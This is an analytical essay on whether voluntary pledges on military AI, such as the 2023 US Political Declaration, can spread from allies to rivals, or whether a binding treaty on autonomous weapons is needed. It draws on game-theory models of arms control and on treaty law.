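# Military AI agreements among allies and rivals: can voluntary pledges spread, and is binding law needed?

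## The claim and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to manage supplies, sort intelligence, suggest targets and, in some weapons, attack without a further human decision. No treaty deals specifically with these uses. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Since 2023, governments have also issued voluntary statements on military AI in general, including a declaration drafted by the United States and joined mostly by its allies and partners.

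A common objection to voluntary pledges is that they hold only among states that already agree and cannot reach rivals such as Russia and China, so governments should conclude a treaty instead. That conclusion about law does not follow from the claims about allies and rivals. Seeing why requires distinguishing military AI from autonomous weapons, and a binding rule from a strict one.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

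Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, much of it unrelated to weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by two Pentagon officials, lists payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion alongside battlefield decision aids and the merging of surveillance data.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflict, wants a treaty on such weapons. The United States does not, but its 2024 submission to the UN defines them in nearly the same words as the ICRC (2026). The American definition depends on what the weapon does, not on how sophisticated its software is, so an autonomous weapon need not contain anything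 a programmer today would call AI. The definition therefore covers Phalanx, a decades-old naval gun system that shoots down incoming missiles.

Software that picks out possible targets for an officer to approve is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, because a person still authorises the attack. Edwards (2026) drew this distinction in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, a report on treaty talks in Geneva. In practice the difference can be small. The United States concedes that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment over the use of force.

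The two main proposals, an American pledge and a UN treaty, differ in scope, which matters when comparing them. The American declaration applies to every military use of AI, while the treaty under discussion at the UN would apply only to autonomous weapons and would not cover targeting aids. The State Department (2023) accordingly described its declaration as "complementary to, but independent of" the UN talks, and a government can support both without contradiction.

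The definition is also disputed. The State Department argued in the same 2023 statement that states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing, so a negotiation would probably fail. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a US non-profit that campaigns for a treaty, calls the demand for an agreed definition a "red herring" useful to states that do not want a treaty. The American and ICRC wordings match closely, which gives the campaigners some support. But a definition wide enough to include Phalanx cannot by itself determine which weapons to forbid, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

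### Treaties and political declarations

A treaty creates obligations under international law, but only for the states that join it. A political declaration is a public statement of intent that creates no legal obligation, so a government that breaks one risks embarrassment but not legal responsibility for the breach. Even without a new treaty or declaration, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges every state to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon it uses. American officials regard that law as a sufficient framework for autonomous weapons, but the ICRC, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), says the law "does not provide all the answers".

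The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, where a decision fails if any party objects. A new agreement there would take the form of a protocol, which each party could accept or decline. Most of the discussion is based on a "two-tier" design that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) version would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict all others by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use.

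The United States has also endorsed two tiers. It submitted draft articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The first tier would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully under existing rules, such as those designed to target civilians, but it includes no general ban on weapons that target people. Governments that support two tiers can therefore still disagree widely about what each tier should contain.

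Legal form is also separate from depth, meaning how much an agreement requires states to change what they would otherwise do. A treaty can be vague and lack inspections, and a voluntary text could in principle set precise limits and invite inspectors. Anyone who says binding law would do better than a pledge needs to specify whether the improvement would come from its being binding or from the stricter content they expect it to have.

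### The 2023 Political Declaration

The State Department presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, the first version contained twelve practices. The final version, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates to 9 November of that year, has ten. Under these ten measures, states should:

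- have their military organisations adopt the principles and put them into practice;
- take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI consistent with international law, and consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons;
- take active steps to minimise unintended bias;
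- ensure that the people who develop, deploy and use these systems exercise appropriate care;
- develop systems with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can examine and audit;
- train the people who use a system or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and do not trust it too readily;
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
- test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor any that continue to learn;
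- build in safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

The measures set out what states "should" do, but another passage is firmer and says the endorsing states "will" implement them. These states also undertake to make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, support other efforts towards lawful use, keep talking to each other, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world. Because spreading the rules is one of the Declaration's own aims, it is fair to judge it by whether they spread.

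The commentary by Steene and Jenks, one of whom worked on the text, shows how much discretion states keep. The audits are internal, and outsiders gain no right to see a state's data or design records. Senior oversight covers development and deployment but not use, for which Steene and Jenks point to other measures. The word "appropriate" qualifies the legal steps, the care, the testing and the safeguards. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, arguing that a system whose failure would be catastrophic deserves heavier testing than one whose failure would be a nuisance. That is sensible engineering advice, but the flexibility also leaves each government to judge its own compliance.

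The Declaration does not prohibit any weapon or any use of AI. It calls for a responsible human chain of command but does not require a human decision before each attack. It has no means of verification, such as inspectors, a common reporting format, or a body to examine what states choose to publish, and it sets no penalty for a breach. On the day of the launch, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, said that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and "then violate them with impunity" (*U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*, 2023). He is right, though much of the same criticism would apply to a treaty without inspections or penalties.

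The Declaration also had little depth for the United States, which wrote it. The State Department said the text built on existing Pentagon policy and that the United States had already published policies to implement every practice in it. Any change in behaviour would have to come from states with looser rules.

The Declaration's text sets no condition on who may endorse it, and at the launch the American under secretary for arms control, Bonnie Jenkins, invited "all states" to join, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). By November 2023, 45 countries had done so. Critics sometimes describe the Declaration as an agreement for allies only, and most of the endorsing states are American allies or partners. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, noted China's absence. Austria, which has long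 pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, agreed to help chair the endorsing states' working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

Rivals were free to join, so their absence is some evidence about their choices, though it is unclear how much. The United States had modelled the text on its own policies, and the State Department promoted it by contrasting American transparency with the "opaque policies of Russia and China". A government might stay out because it rejects the rules, or because it does not want to sign up to a rival's project.

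### Three claims and a missing premise

The argument against voluntary pledges breaks down into these claims:

- **Claim A:** allies agree on limits to military AI more easily than rivals do.
- **Claim B:** agreements among allies do not spread to rivals.
- **Claim C:** binding law is therefore necessary.

Even if claims A and B are both true, they describe what happens to voluntary agreements and leave open what a rival would do if offered a treaty. If Russia stays out of a pledge because it wants to remain free to build autonomous weapons, it has a stronger reason to stay out of a treaty, since the treaty would bind it. A treaty places no obligations on a state that does not join. So the conclusion that binding law is necessary requires a further premise, that either rivals who refuse a pledge would accept a treaty or a treaty would work without them.

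There are good reasons to think that rivals might accept a binding treaty. A state may refuse a pledge because it does not trust others to keep it, and a treaty with verification could remove that worry. A state that dislikes a text written by the United States may also accept one that it helped to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute points out that states concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War. Recent diplomacy is less encouraging. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that most CCW parties favoured negotiating binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the November 2026 conference ended with Russia refusing even the word "negotiate".

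The alternative, that a treaty would work without the major military powers, depends on what the treaty is meant to achieve. It might restrain its members more firmly than a pledge does, which would be worth having but would not answer the complaint about rivals. Or it might change how countries outside it behave, for example by making a weapon disreputable or its parts harder to buy. American officials fear a worse result, which Breaking Defense (2023) summarised as a treaty that would hobble the countries that comply. In November 2026 the United States objected, in a working paper quoted by Edwards, to separate legal regimes that would apply only to countries that ratified them.

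Advocates of a treaty also make arguments that do not depend on rivals. The ICRC (2026) mainly cites the danger to civilians and the loss of human control over force. It regretted that the November conference failed to agree a clear mandate for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, wants law to cover targeting tools as well as autonomous weapons and dismisses the REAIM summits' texts as "unenforceable guidelines". US officials prefer voluntary commitments because, they argue, governments can adopt and update them faster as technology changes. In 2023 the State Department said only that it was "not the right time" for treaty negotiations, but by 2026 the US government was calling a treaty unnecessary.

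The American case rests on its own premise that the rules will spread, because the State Department presented the Declaration as a step towards an international consensus. If claim B is right and the rules do not spread, the Declaration's value depends on what it changes among the states that have endorsed it.

### What would count as evidence

For claim A, a count of signatures is weak evidence, because allies who endorse a text that matches their existing policies show only that those policies match. A record of allies accepting burdensome limits sooner, or more often, than rivals do would be better evidence. Deep agreements between enemies would count against the claim, and so would disagreement among allies once a text demands more of them. There is already some sign of such disagreement. The Straits Times reported that before the November 2026 conference, Britain, France and Germany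 proposed negotiations that left the legal status of the result open, while the United States wanted a five-year mandate for a non-binding text. On binding rules, the United States was closer to Russia than to its European allies.

Claim B gains support each year that rivals stay out and keep doing what the allied rules discourage. It loses support if a rival endorses the text, writes the same rule into its own military doctrine, or accepts it in a separate agreement. Adopting a rule after the allies do would not be enough to show their influence, since a rival might adopt testing standards simply because faulty weapons endanger its own troops. Borrowed wording or officials who cite the earlier text would be signs of influence. China's conduct in 2023 is mixed evidence. It stayed out of the American declaration but joined a separate call to action at the Hague summit, to which the organisers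 had not invited Russia. China was evidently willing to sign a voluntary text alongside the United States, but the call was very general, and signing it does not show whether China would accept a treaty.

The claim that binding law is necessary depends on its missing premise. That premise would gain support if rivals had refused a voluntary commitment and later ratified a binding one, or if treaties had changed the behaviour of powerful states that never joined. States that resist both forms for the same reasons would count against it, as would members that abandon a treaty once a non-member threatens them. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument by August, but the premise concerns the few military powers outside that majority. Good compliance among a treaty's members is also ambiguous evidence, because governments tend to join treaties they already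 intend to keep. Showing that the law caused the compliance requires comparing members with similar states that made only a political promise or none.

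## What models of cooperation predict for allies and for rivals

In February 2026, during a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible restrictions but not wanting to limit themselves while their adversaries press ahead (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The term has an exact meaning in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some limits on military AI fit that meaning and others do not, and the models predict different outcomes for the two groups.

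### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Suppose two states each choose between restraining a weapons programme and arming. Four payoffs are possible for each state:

- **T** (temptation), for arming while the other side restrains itself;
- **R** (reward), when both restrain themselves;
- **P** (punishment), when both arm;
- **S** (the "sucker's payoff"), for restraint while the other side arms.

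The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 5 | 1 |

If its rival doesn't arm, a state gets 5 by arming and 3 by not arming. If the rival arms, the state gets 1 by arming and 0 by not arming. Each state therefore arms regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. A promise not to arm, whether legally binding or not, doesn't change this outcome unless the state loses something by breaking it.

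Governments face the choice again and again, however, and that can change the result. Suppose each state restrains itself until it finds the other cheating, then arms for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. It is low when leaders are impatient or expect the agreement to lapse anyway. A state that keeps the agreement receives R in every period, a stream worth

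R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats, and escapes discovery for k periods, receives T in each of those periods and P ever after:

[T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P] / (1 − δ).

Restraint lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

**δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, and the weight on the next period must be at least:

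| Periods before discovery (k) | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive, but a government will still keep the agreement if it values a payoff on the date of discovery at least half as much as the same payoff today. If a period is a year, one with a δ of 0.95 would do so even if it could hide its cheating for a decade. This condition does not depend on friendship or legal form, so rivals who do not trust each other at all can sustain restraint if each can detect violations and respond to them.

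The payoffs are invented, though, and the result is sensitive to them. If cheating alone were worth 20 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.97 with discovery after four periods. The formula also assumes that discovery wipes out the cheater's advantage. If the cheater instead keeps part of its lead and receives 2 per period after discovery, the 0.5 in the condition becomes 0.67. If it continues to receive 3, the same as under mutual restraint, no amount of patience is enough. A secret programme that trained a much better targeting system might leave such a lead, whereas a few hundred extra drones probably would not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that an agreement should be designed to leave the first defector with as small a gain as possible.

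Fast technical change can also shorten the time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival powers stop developing more capable AI while their stocks of computing power keep growing. A secret programme launched later in the pause can use more computing power, so it overtakes the frozen leader sooner. In Gan's main example, the time left to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. From month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement between these two powers could not start.

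Gan chose illustrative inputs, so the dates are not forecasts, and modeled general AI development rather than military use. The mechanism still applies to military agreements. A limit that both sides can safely accept this year may be unsafe in two years, even if neither breaks it. If Gan is right about near-equals, an agreement between the United States and China becomes harder to sustain as the gap between them narrows.

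### Why allies often play a different game

Allies do not usually lose when their partners become stronger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an AI arms race in which a state's security is its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the other side's capability. The coefficient is positive for rivals. For allies it should be close to zero, and it might be negative, since a strong ally provides some protection.

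Suppose a rule requires armed forces to test an AI system rigorously before using it. If Belgium tests and the Netherlands does not, Belgium is hardly less safe, and the Netherlands gains no advantage over Belgium by skipping the tests. Each can therefore judge testing on its merits, and will test whatever the other does if testing saves its own soldiers from faulty weapons. Game theorists call this "harmony", and an agreement here mostly records what the parties would have done anyway.

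This supports the claim that allies agree more easily, but it also means that agreement among allies is poor evidence about rivals, because the same text might create a harmony game for allies and a dilemma for rivals.

Brekelmans's dilemma is mainly between the states that might sign a pledge and the adversaries that would not. A Dutch promise to Belgium does not restrain Russia. If a group of allies gave up a weapon that Russia kept, the whole group would receive the sucker's payoff, even if its members all kept their word to each other. The model therefore predicts that allies will readily agree on measures that put them at little disadvantage against a common rival, such as training and testing, and will resist measures that put them at a greater one. American officials have the same worry about a treaty that constrains only the countries that comply.

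Allies can still quarrel over whose rules to adopt. Two armies that want to share targeting data both gain from a common standard, but each would prefer its own. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies standard-setting as this kind of problem and capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. It also models a negotiation between two rivals over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. To do so, it assumes how each side ranks the outcomes, though the ranking is a reasonable guess at a defence minister's preferences.

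### Accidents and unintended escalation

Rivals also have some interests in common. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, gives the example of two people who meet on a path and need to know whether to pass on the left or the right. Neither gains by secretly going to the wrong side. Rules to prevent accidental escalation can work the same way. For example, two navies could agree on how their uncrewed boats will behave near each other, and on a signal for a boat that has malfunctioned. A navy that broke the agreement would mainly raise the risk of a fight it did not want.

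R is now at least as large as T, so the right-hand side of the formula is zero or negative and the condition holds for any δ, even if a government places no value on the future. The parties need a clear rule and some confidence that the other side has understood it, but they do not need inspectors or penalties. Agreements of this kind ought to spread to rivals, and making them legally binding ought to add little.

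Rivals that both want to avoid war can still face dangers that are not coordination problems. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* quotes Schelling's comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union to duellists. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would gain by shooting first. Without that assurance, each could gain by shooting first. An AI system that helped one side find the other's missile launchers could remove the assurance and turn a coordination problem into one where each side is tempted to strike first. A government that wins concessions by appearing reckless may also not want clear rules.

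In an intermediate case, the "trust dilemma", each side prefers to restrain itself if the other does but to arm if the other arms. Restraint then fails because a side fears the other will arm, not because it hopes to gain by arming alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has this structure because an uncontrolled system would ruin the winner too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that this is true only under some conditions. In its model of two states, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. Both may pause, both may race, both may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. Racing is most likely when the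 two are nearly level.

These results do not fully apply to ordinary military AI. A target-recognition system that fails will harm civilians and perhaps the soldiers using it, but it will not ruin both countries, so a rival has less reason to hold back.

These models are hard to apply to AI because governments may not know which game they are in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates how much can depend on one unknown number, the risk of disaster. In a single round of its race, two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. Both prefer unsafe development, so there is nothing to agree on, a situation called "deadlock". But unsafe developers accumulate a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance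 of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. Two defence ministries could easily hold estimates on opposite sides of such a threshold, and then only one of them would see anything to gain from an agreement.

### Bargaining over the terms

The repeated game starts with the terms already settled. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that states must first decide which agreement to enforce, and that this is often harder. His model has two phases. In the first, two states each prefer either of two deals to no deal, but favour different ones. Each holds out for its favourite, forgoing the benefits of an agreement until one gives way. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms. Fearon's condition for enforcement is the formula above written in continuous time,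 with a detection lag in place of k.

Patience has opposite effects on the two phases, so the states best placed to keep an agreement may be the slowest to reach one. Patience makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes better terms worth waiting for, since a state will enjoy them for longer. Fearon gives a case in which the better deal is 20% better than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the game, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. If they discounted by only 5%, the average wait would be two years.

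Fearon sees this pattern in the early Cold War. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He argued that this superior potential gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, thought that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, either in this case or when a rival stays out of a pledge on military AI. China might reject any limits, or it might expect to get better terms later.

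Fearon's argument suggests that rivals will resist joining an agreement that others have already written. A lopsided agreement is also harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by breaking it. But the 2023 Political Declaration requires so little that its terms hardly seem worth a long dispute.

Where states doubt that they could enforce any agreement, Fearon expects them to discuss how monitoring might work, make vague commitments for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The Declaration resembles the vague commitments. He cites a related argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that states make agreements only as deep as they expect they can enforce. If that is right, voluntary pledges are weak partly because enforcement is poor, and giving the same content legal force would not fix that. Advocates of a treaty also face the problem that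 making the rules more durable and enforceable gives each state more reason to fight over the wording.

Fearon's model fits AI imperfectly. It has two states and two possible deals, while the talks on autonomous weapons involve scores of governments and many drafts. Each state in the model also knows what each deal is worth to it. No defence ministry can say with confidence what it would lose by giving up, for example, drones that choose their own targets, because that depends on what the next generation of drones and countermeasures can do.

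Fast change might even help states sign an agreement. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when a deal's benefits will be short-lived, because they gain less by holding out for better terms. Rivals might find a two-year arrangement on military AI easier to conclude than a permanent one, though the short horizon would also make it more tempting to break. Changes of leadership and social unrest can also create opportunities for arms control between adversaries, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of a 2026 book.

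### Monitoring and military secrets

Rivals seldom let each other check for violations, even though doing so could in principle allow them to keep an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another wants to be sure that it has not. Monitoring must reveal enough to make secret arming unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use the information to attack or build up its own forces. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Where spies and satellites already provide enough information, the states can agree without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a "closed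 deal".

In their model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections gave away no useful secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the other side's response. Perfect monitoring would leave each state no worse off militarily than without the agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race. A large T alone therefore does not rule out arms control between rivals.

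Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and nobody could mistake it for a merchant vessel. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. It wanted to hide this from other countries, including France, which relied on a British promise of protection against Germany. Because allies can also have things to hide from each other, they may agree quickly on principles but disagree about inspections.

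According to Coe and Vaynman, a weapon is harder to limit if it is small, quick to produce or deploy, or similar to civilian goods. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance. Military AI is closer to cyber weapons, since much of it is software and some of it runs on ordinary computers. The model predicts that rivals will accept limits on conduct they can already observe, such as where large uncrewed ships sail, much sooner than limits on how a weapon chooses its targets. An allied pledge without inspections does not help rivals agree on how weapons may choose targets.

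Coe and Vaynman's model counts as a deal any arrangement that both sides would rather keep than break, whether it is a treaty or a political promise. A treaty could help by sending in inspectors whom both sides trust, or by adopting devices that reveal only whether a weapon is forbidden. The United States and the Soviet Union used such a sensor at a missile factory under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The benefit of a treaty would come from the inspectors and the sensor, not from its legal form. Trust in inspectors is fragile. American intelligence penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s, and Iraq obstructed visits to the sites connected to Saddam Hussein's personal security.

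The model assumes that an inspector with enough access can be almost certain of catching a violation. That is plausible for missiles but may be too optimistic for AI. A drone could receive new software the day after it passed inspection, and how quickly anyone could find out is uncertain. Full access might then expose a state's secrets without reassuring its rival.

### How many states must take part

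Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma from two players to many. Each player does better by staying unrestrained, whatever the others do, but benefits as more of the others restrain themselves. He asks how large a group must be for its members to gain by restraining themselves together, even if no one else does.

Suppose that a state loses 3 by restraining itself and gives every other state a benefit of 1. In a group of four, each member breaks even, because it gains 3 from its partners and loses 3. In a group of five, each member comes out 1 ahead, so the group is worth forming. But an outsider gains 5 from the same group and loses nothing, and each member would do better by leaving, because it would gain 4 from the remaining four members instead of coming out 1 ahead.

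Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studies this second problem for countries that share a natural resource. No outside authority can enforce their agreement, so it must be in each member's interest to stay. One of his models determines the number of members and the terms together. In the other, the countries interact repeatedly and can threaten only punishments that they would not later prefer to renegotiate away. In both models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. For military AI, this suggests that a broad agreement will lose members unless it requires little of them.

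Counting members can also mislead when an agreement's success depends on who stays out. Schelling contrasts whaling with building a lighthouse. Ship owners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost. Whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough outsiders keep killing whales, however many whalers have joined. Rules that make a state's own weapons more reliable are like the lighthouse, because even a small group can benefit from them. A ban on autonomous weapons is more like the whaling agreement if its purpose is to avoid ever facing such weapons in battle. The few heavily armed states that stay out would then matter more than the number that join.

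Whether outsiders join an agreement depends on how their incentives change as it grows. In some of Schelling's examples, each new member increases the advantage of staying out, and in others each new member reduces it. Limits on weapons probably fit the first pattern, because a state that keeps its autonomous weapons gains a greater edge as more of its potential opponents give theirs up. Common signals and procedures become more useful as more states adopt them, so they have a better chance of spreading from allies to rivals.

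Both sets of results need adjusting for AI. Schelling starts with identical players, although he notes that one player can count as several. Any realistic count would give the United States, China and Russia far more weight than most other states. The number of players also varies with the technology. Few countries can train the most advanced AI models, which favours an agreement among them, but many can buy or assemble armed drones. Barrett's pessimism therefore applies more to cheap autonomous weapons than to the largest AI systems.

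Schelling's title refers to hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, though one told *Newsweek* in 1969 that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. The most intuitive case for binding law is that a rule can free people from a choice none of them likes. But a hockey league can impose its rule on every team, while a treaty can't be imposed on every state. To work as well as a helmet rule, a military AI treaty would have to put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

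## What a treaty would add to a declaration in law

For states that join, a treaty changes the consequences of a breach and how they can leave. How much this matters depends on what the treaty requires. In September 2026, governments agreed on a text that could become the basis for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and most of it restates existing law.

### From promise to obligation

Suppose a state promises in a political declaration to test its autonomous weapons, then sends untested ones into battle. Other governments can protest or stop sharing technology, as they can over any policy they dislike. If the promise were in a treaty, the state would also have committed an internationally wrongful act. The UN International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the consequences. The state must stop the violation and repair the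 harm. If it refuses, a state injured by the breach may take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations towards the offender, such as a trade concession, until the offender complies.

These remedies are often weak in practice. An international court can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the CCW has no compulsory court and no inspectors. The injured state would also have to show that the weapons were untested.

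A binding treaty can even hinder the retaliation that sustains restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach normally allows the other parties to suspend the agreement, except for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. If this exception covered a ban on autonomous weapons, a state could not suspend the ban just because its enemy had broken it.

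A state can abandon a declaration immediately, but withdrawing from a treaty would take longer. Withdrawal from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), for example, takes effect after a year, and if the state is then at war, it remains bound until the war ends. A treaty would also restrict partial acceptance. A government can ignore a measure it dislikes in a declaration. Under a treaty, it may attach a reservation that excludes or modifies a particular duty, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose, and other states can object.

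A president or prime minister can usually endorse a declaration alone. Joining a treaty normally takes a signature and then ratification, for which many countries require the legislature's approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. Legislatures may also pass laws to carry out the treaty. Domestic courts can apply these laws, which remain in force when the government changes. All these steps take time, and a CCW protocol enters into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

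A treaty can require its members to punish violations, but it does not automatically make them crimes. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines, for example, requires its members to punish people who break its rules and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians, and a protocol on autonomous weapons could do the same. Deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime, whatever the weapon. It is harder to convict an officer whose weapon strikes an ambulance if neither the officer nor the weapon's designers foresaw the strike. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness would not be enough for a conviction. A treaty could oblige states to create a lesser offence, such as using a weapon outside the conditions in which they had tested it. The United States, Russia and China do not belong to the court, so if they joined such a treaty, enforcement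 would depend mainly on their own prosecutors.

### Why governments choose one form or the other

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) rate an agreement by how far it creates legal obligations, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. Hard law scores high on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as any of them weakens. The 2023 Political Declaration scores low on each. A treaty would be binding but still fairly soft if it told states to exercise "appropriate" human judgment and left each to decide what that meant.

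Abbott and Snidal's theory has conflicting implications for military AI. They recommend hard law where cheating would seriously harm others and be difficult to detect, as in arms control. But they also expect states to prefer soft law where an agreement closely affects national security or has uncertain future effects, because a firm commitment could then do them serious harm. Autonomous weapons fit both descriptions. Abbott and Snidal see soft law as useful in its own right, since it lets governments with different interests start cooperating and learn how a rule would affect them before they commit to more. The United States makes roughly the same argument for the Declaration.

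Charles Lipson (1991) argues in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* that governments may avoid a treaty because they want to act quickly, keep a promise from public view, avoid ratification, or remain free to change the terms. Most of these reasons applied in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy's brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. A treaty would have taken far too long, and the Senate would have had to debate a concession that Kennedy wanted to hide from the public and most of NATO.

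Rivals have particular reason to value these features, because conceding something to an enemy in public is politically dangerous. Two defence ministries could agree privately on how their uncrewed aircraft will behave near each other, and revise the terms as the aircraft change. But other states cannot join a secret understanding, and a later leader may deny that it existed. Lipson thinks treaties have an advantage because they are public and solemn, so a government that breaks one damages its reputation more visibly. He does not think their legal status makes them enforceable like a domestic contract.

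### The text agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the convention's parties, adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus after three years of work. Its mandate was to write them "without prejudging" whether the instrument would be a treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India welcomed the result, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. Rivals can therefore agree on a text about autonomous weapons when it creates no new obligations.

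The elements first describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Shortly before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put the agreed reading of this passage on record. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The description covers a system that receives a category of target and chooses within it, so it would include a weapon that an officer sends to find and attack any tank in an area. Attacks on a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, are not covered.

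The text then affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and sets out prohibitions and regulations based on it. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that their use complies with the law, and describes measures for exercising both. Other measures reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, under a general requirement that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect. The final measures concern responsibility and accountability.

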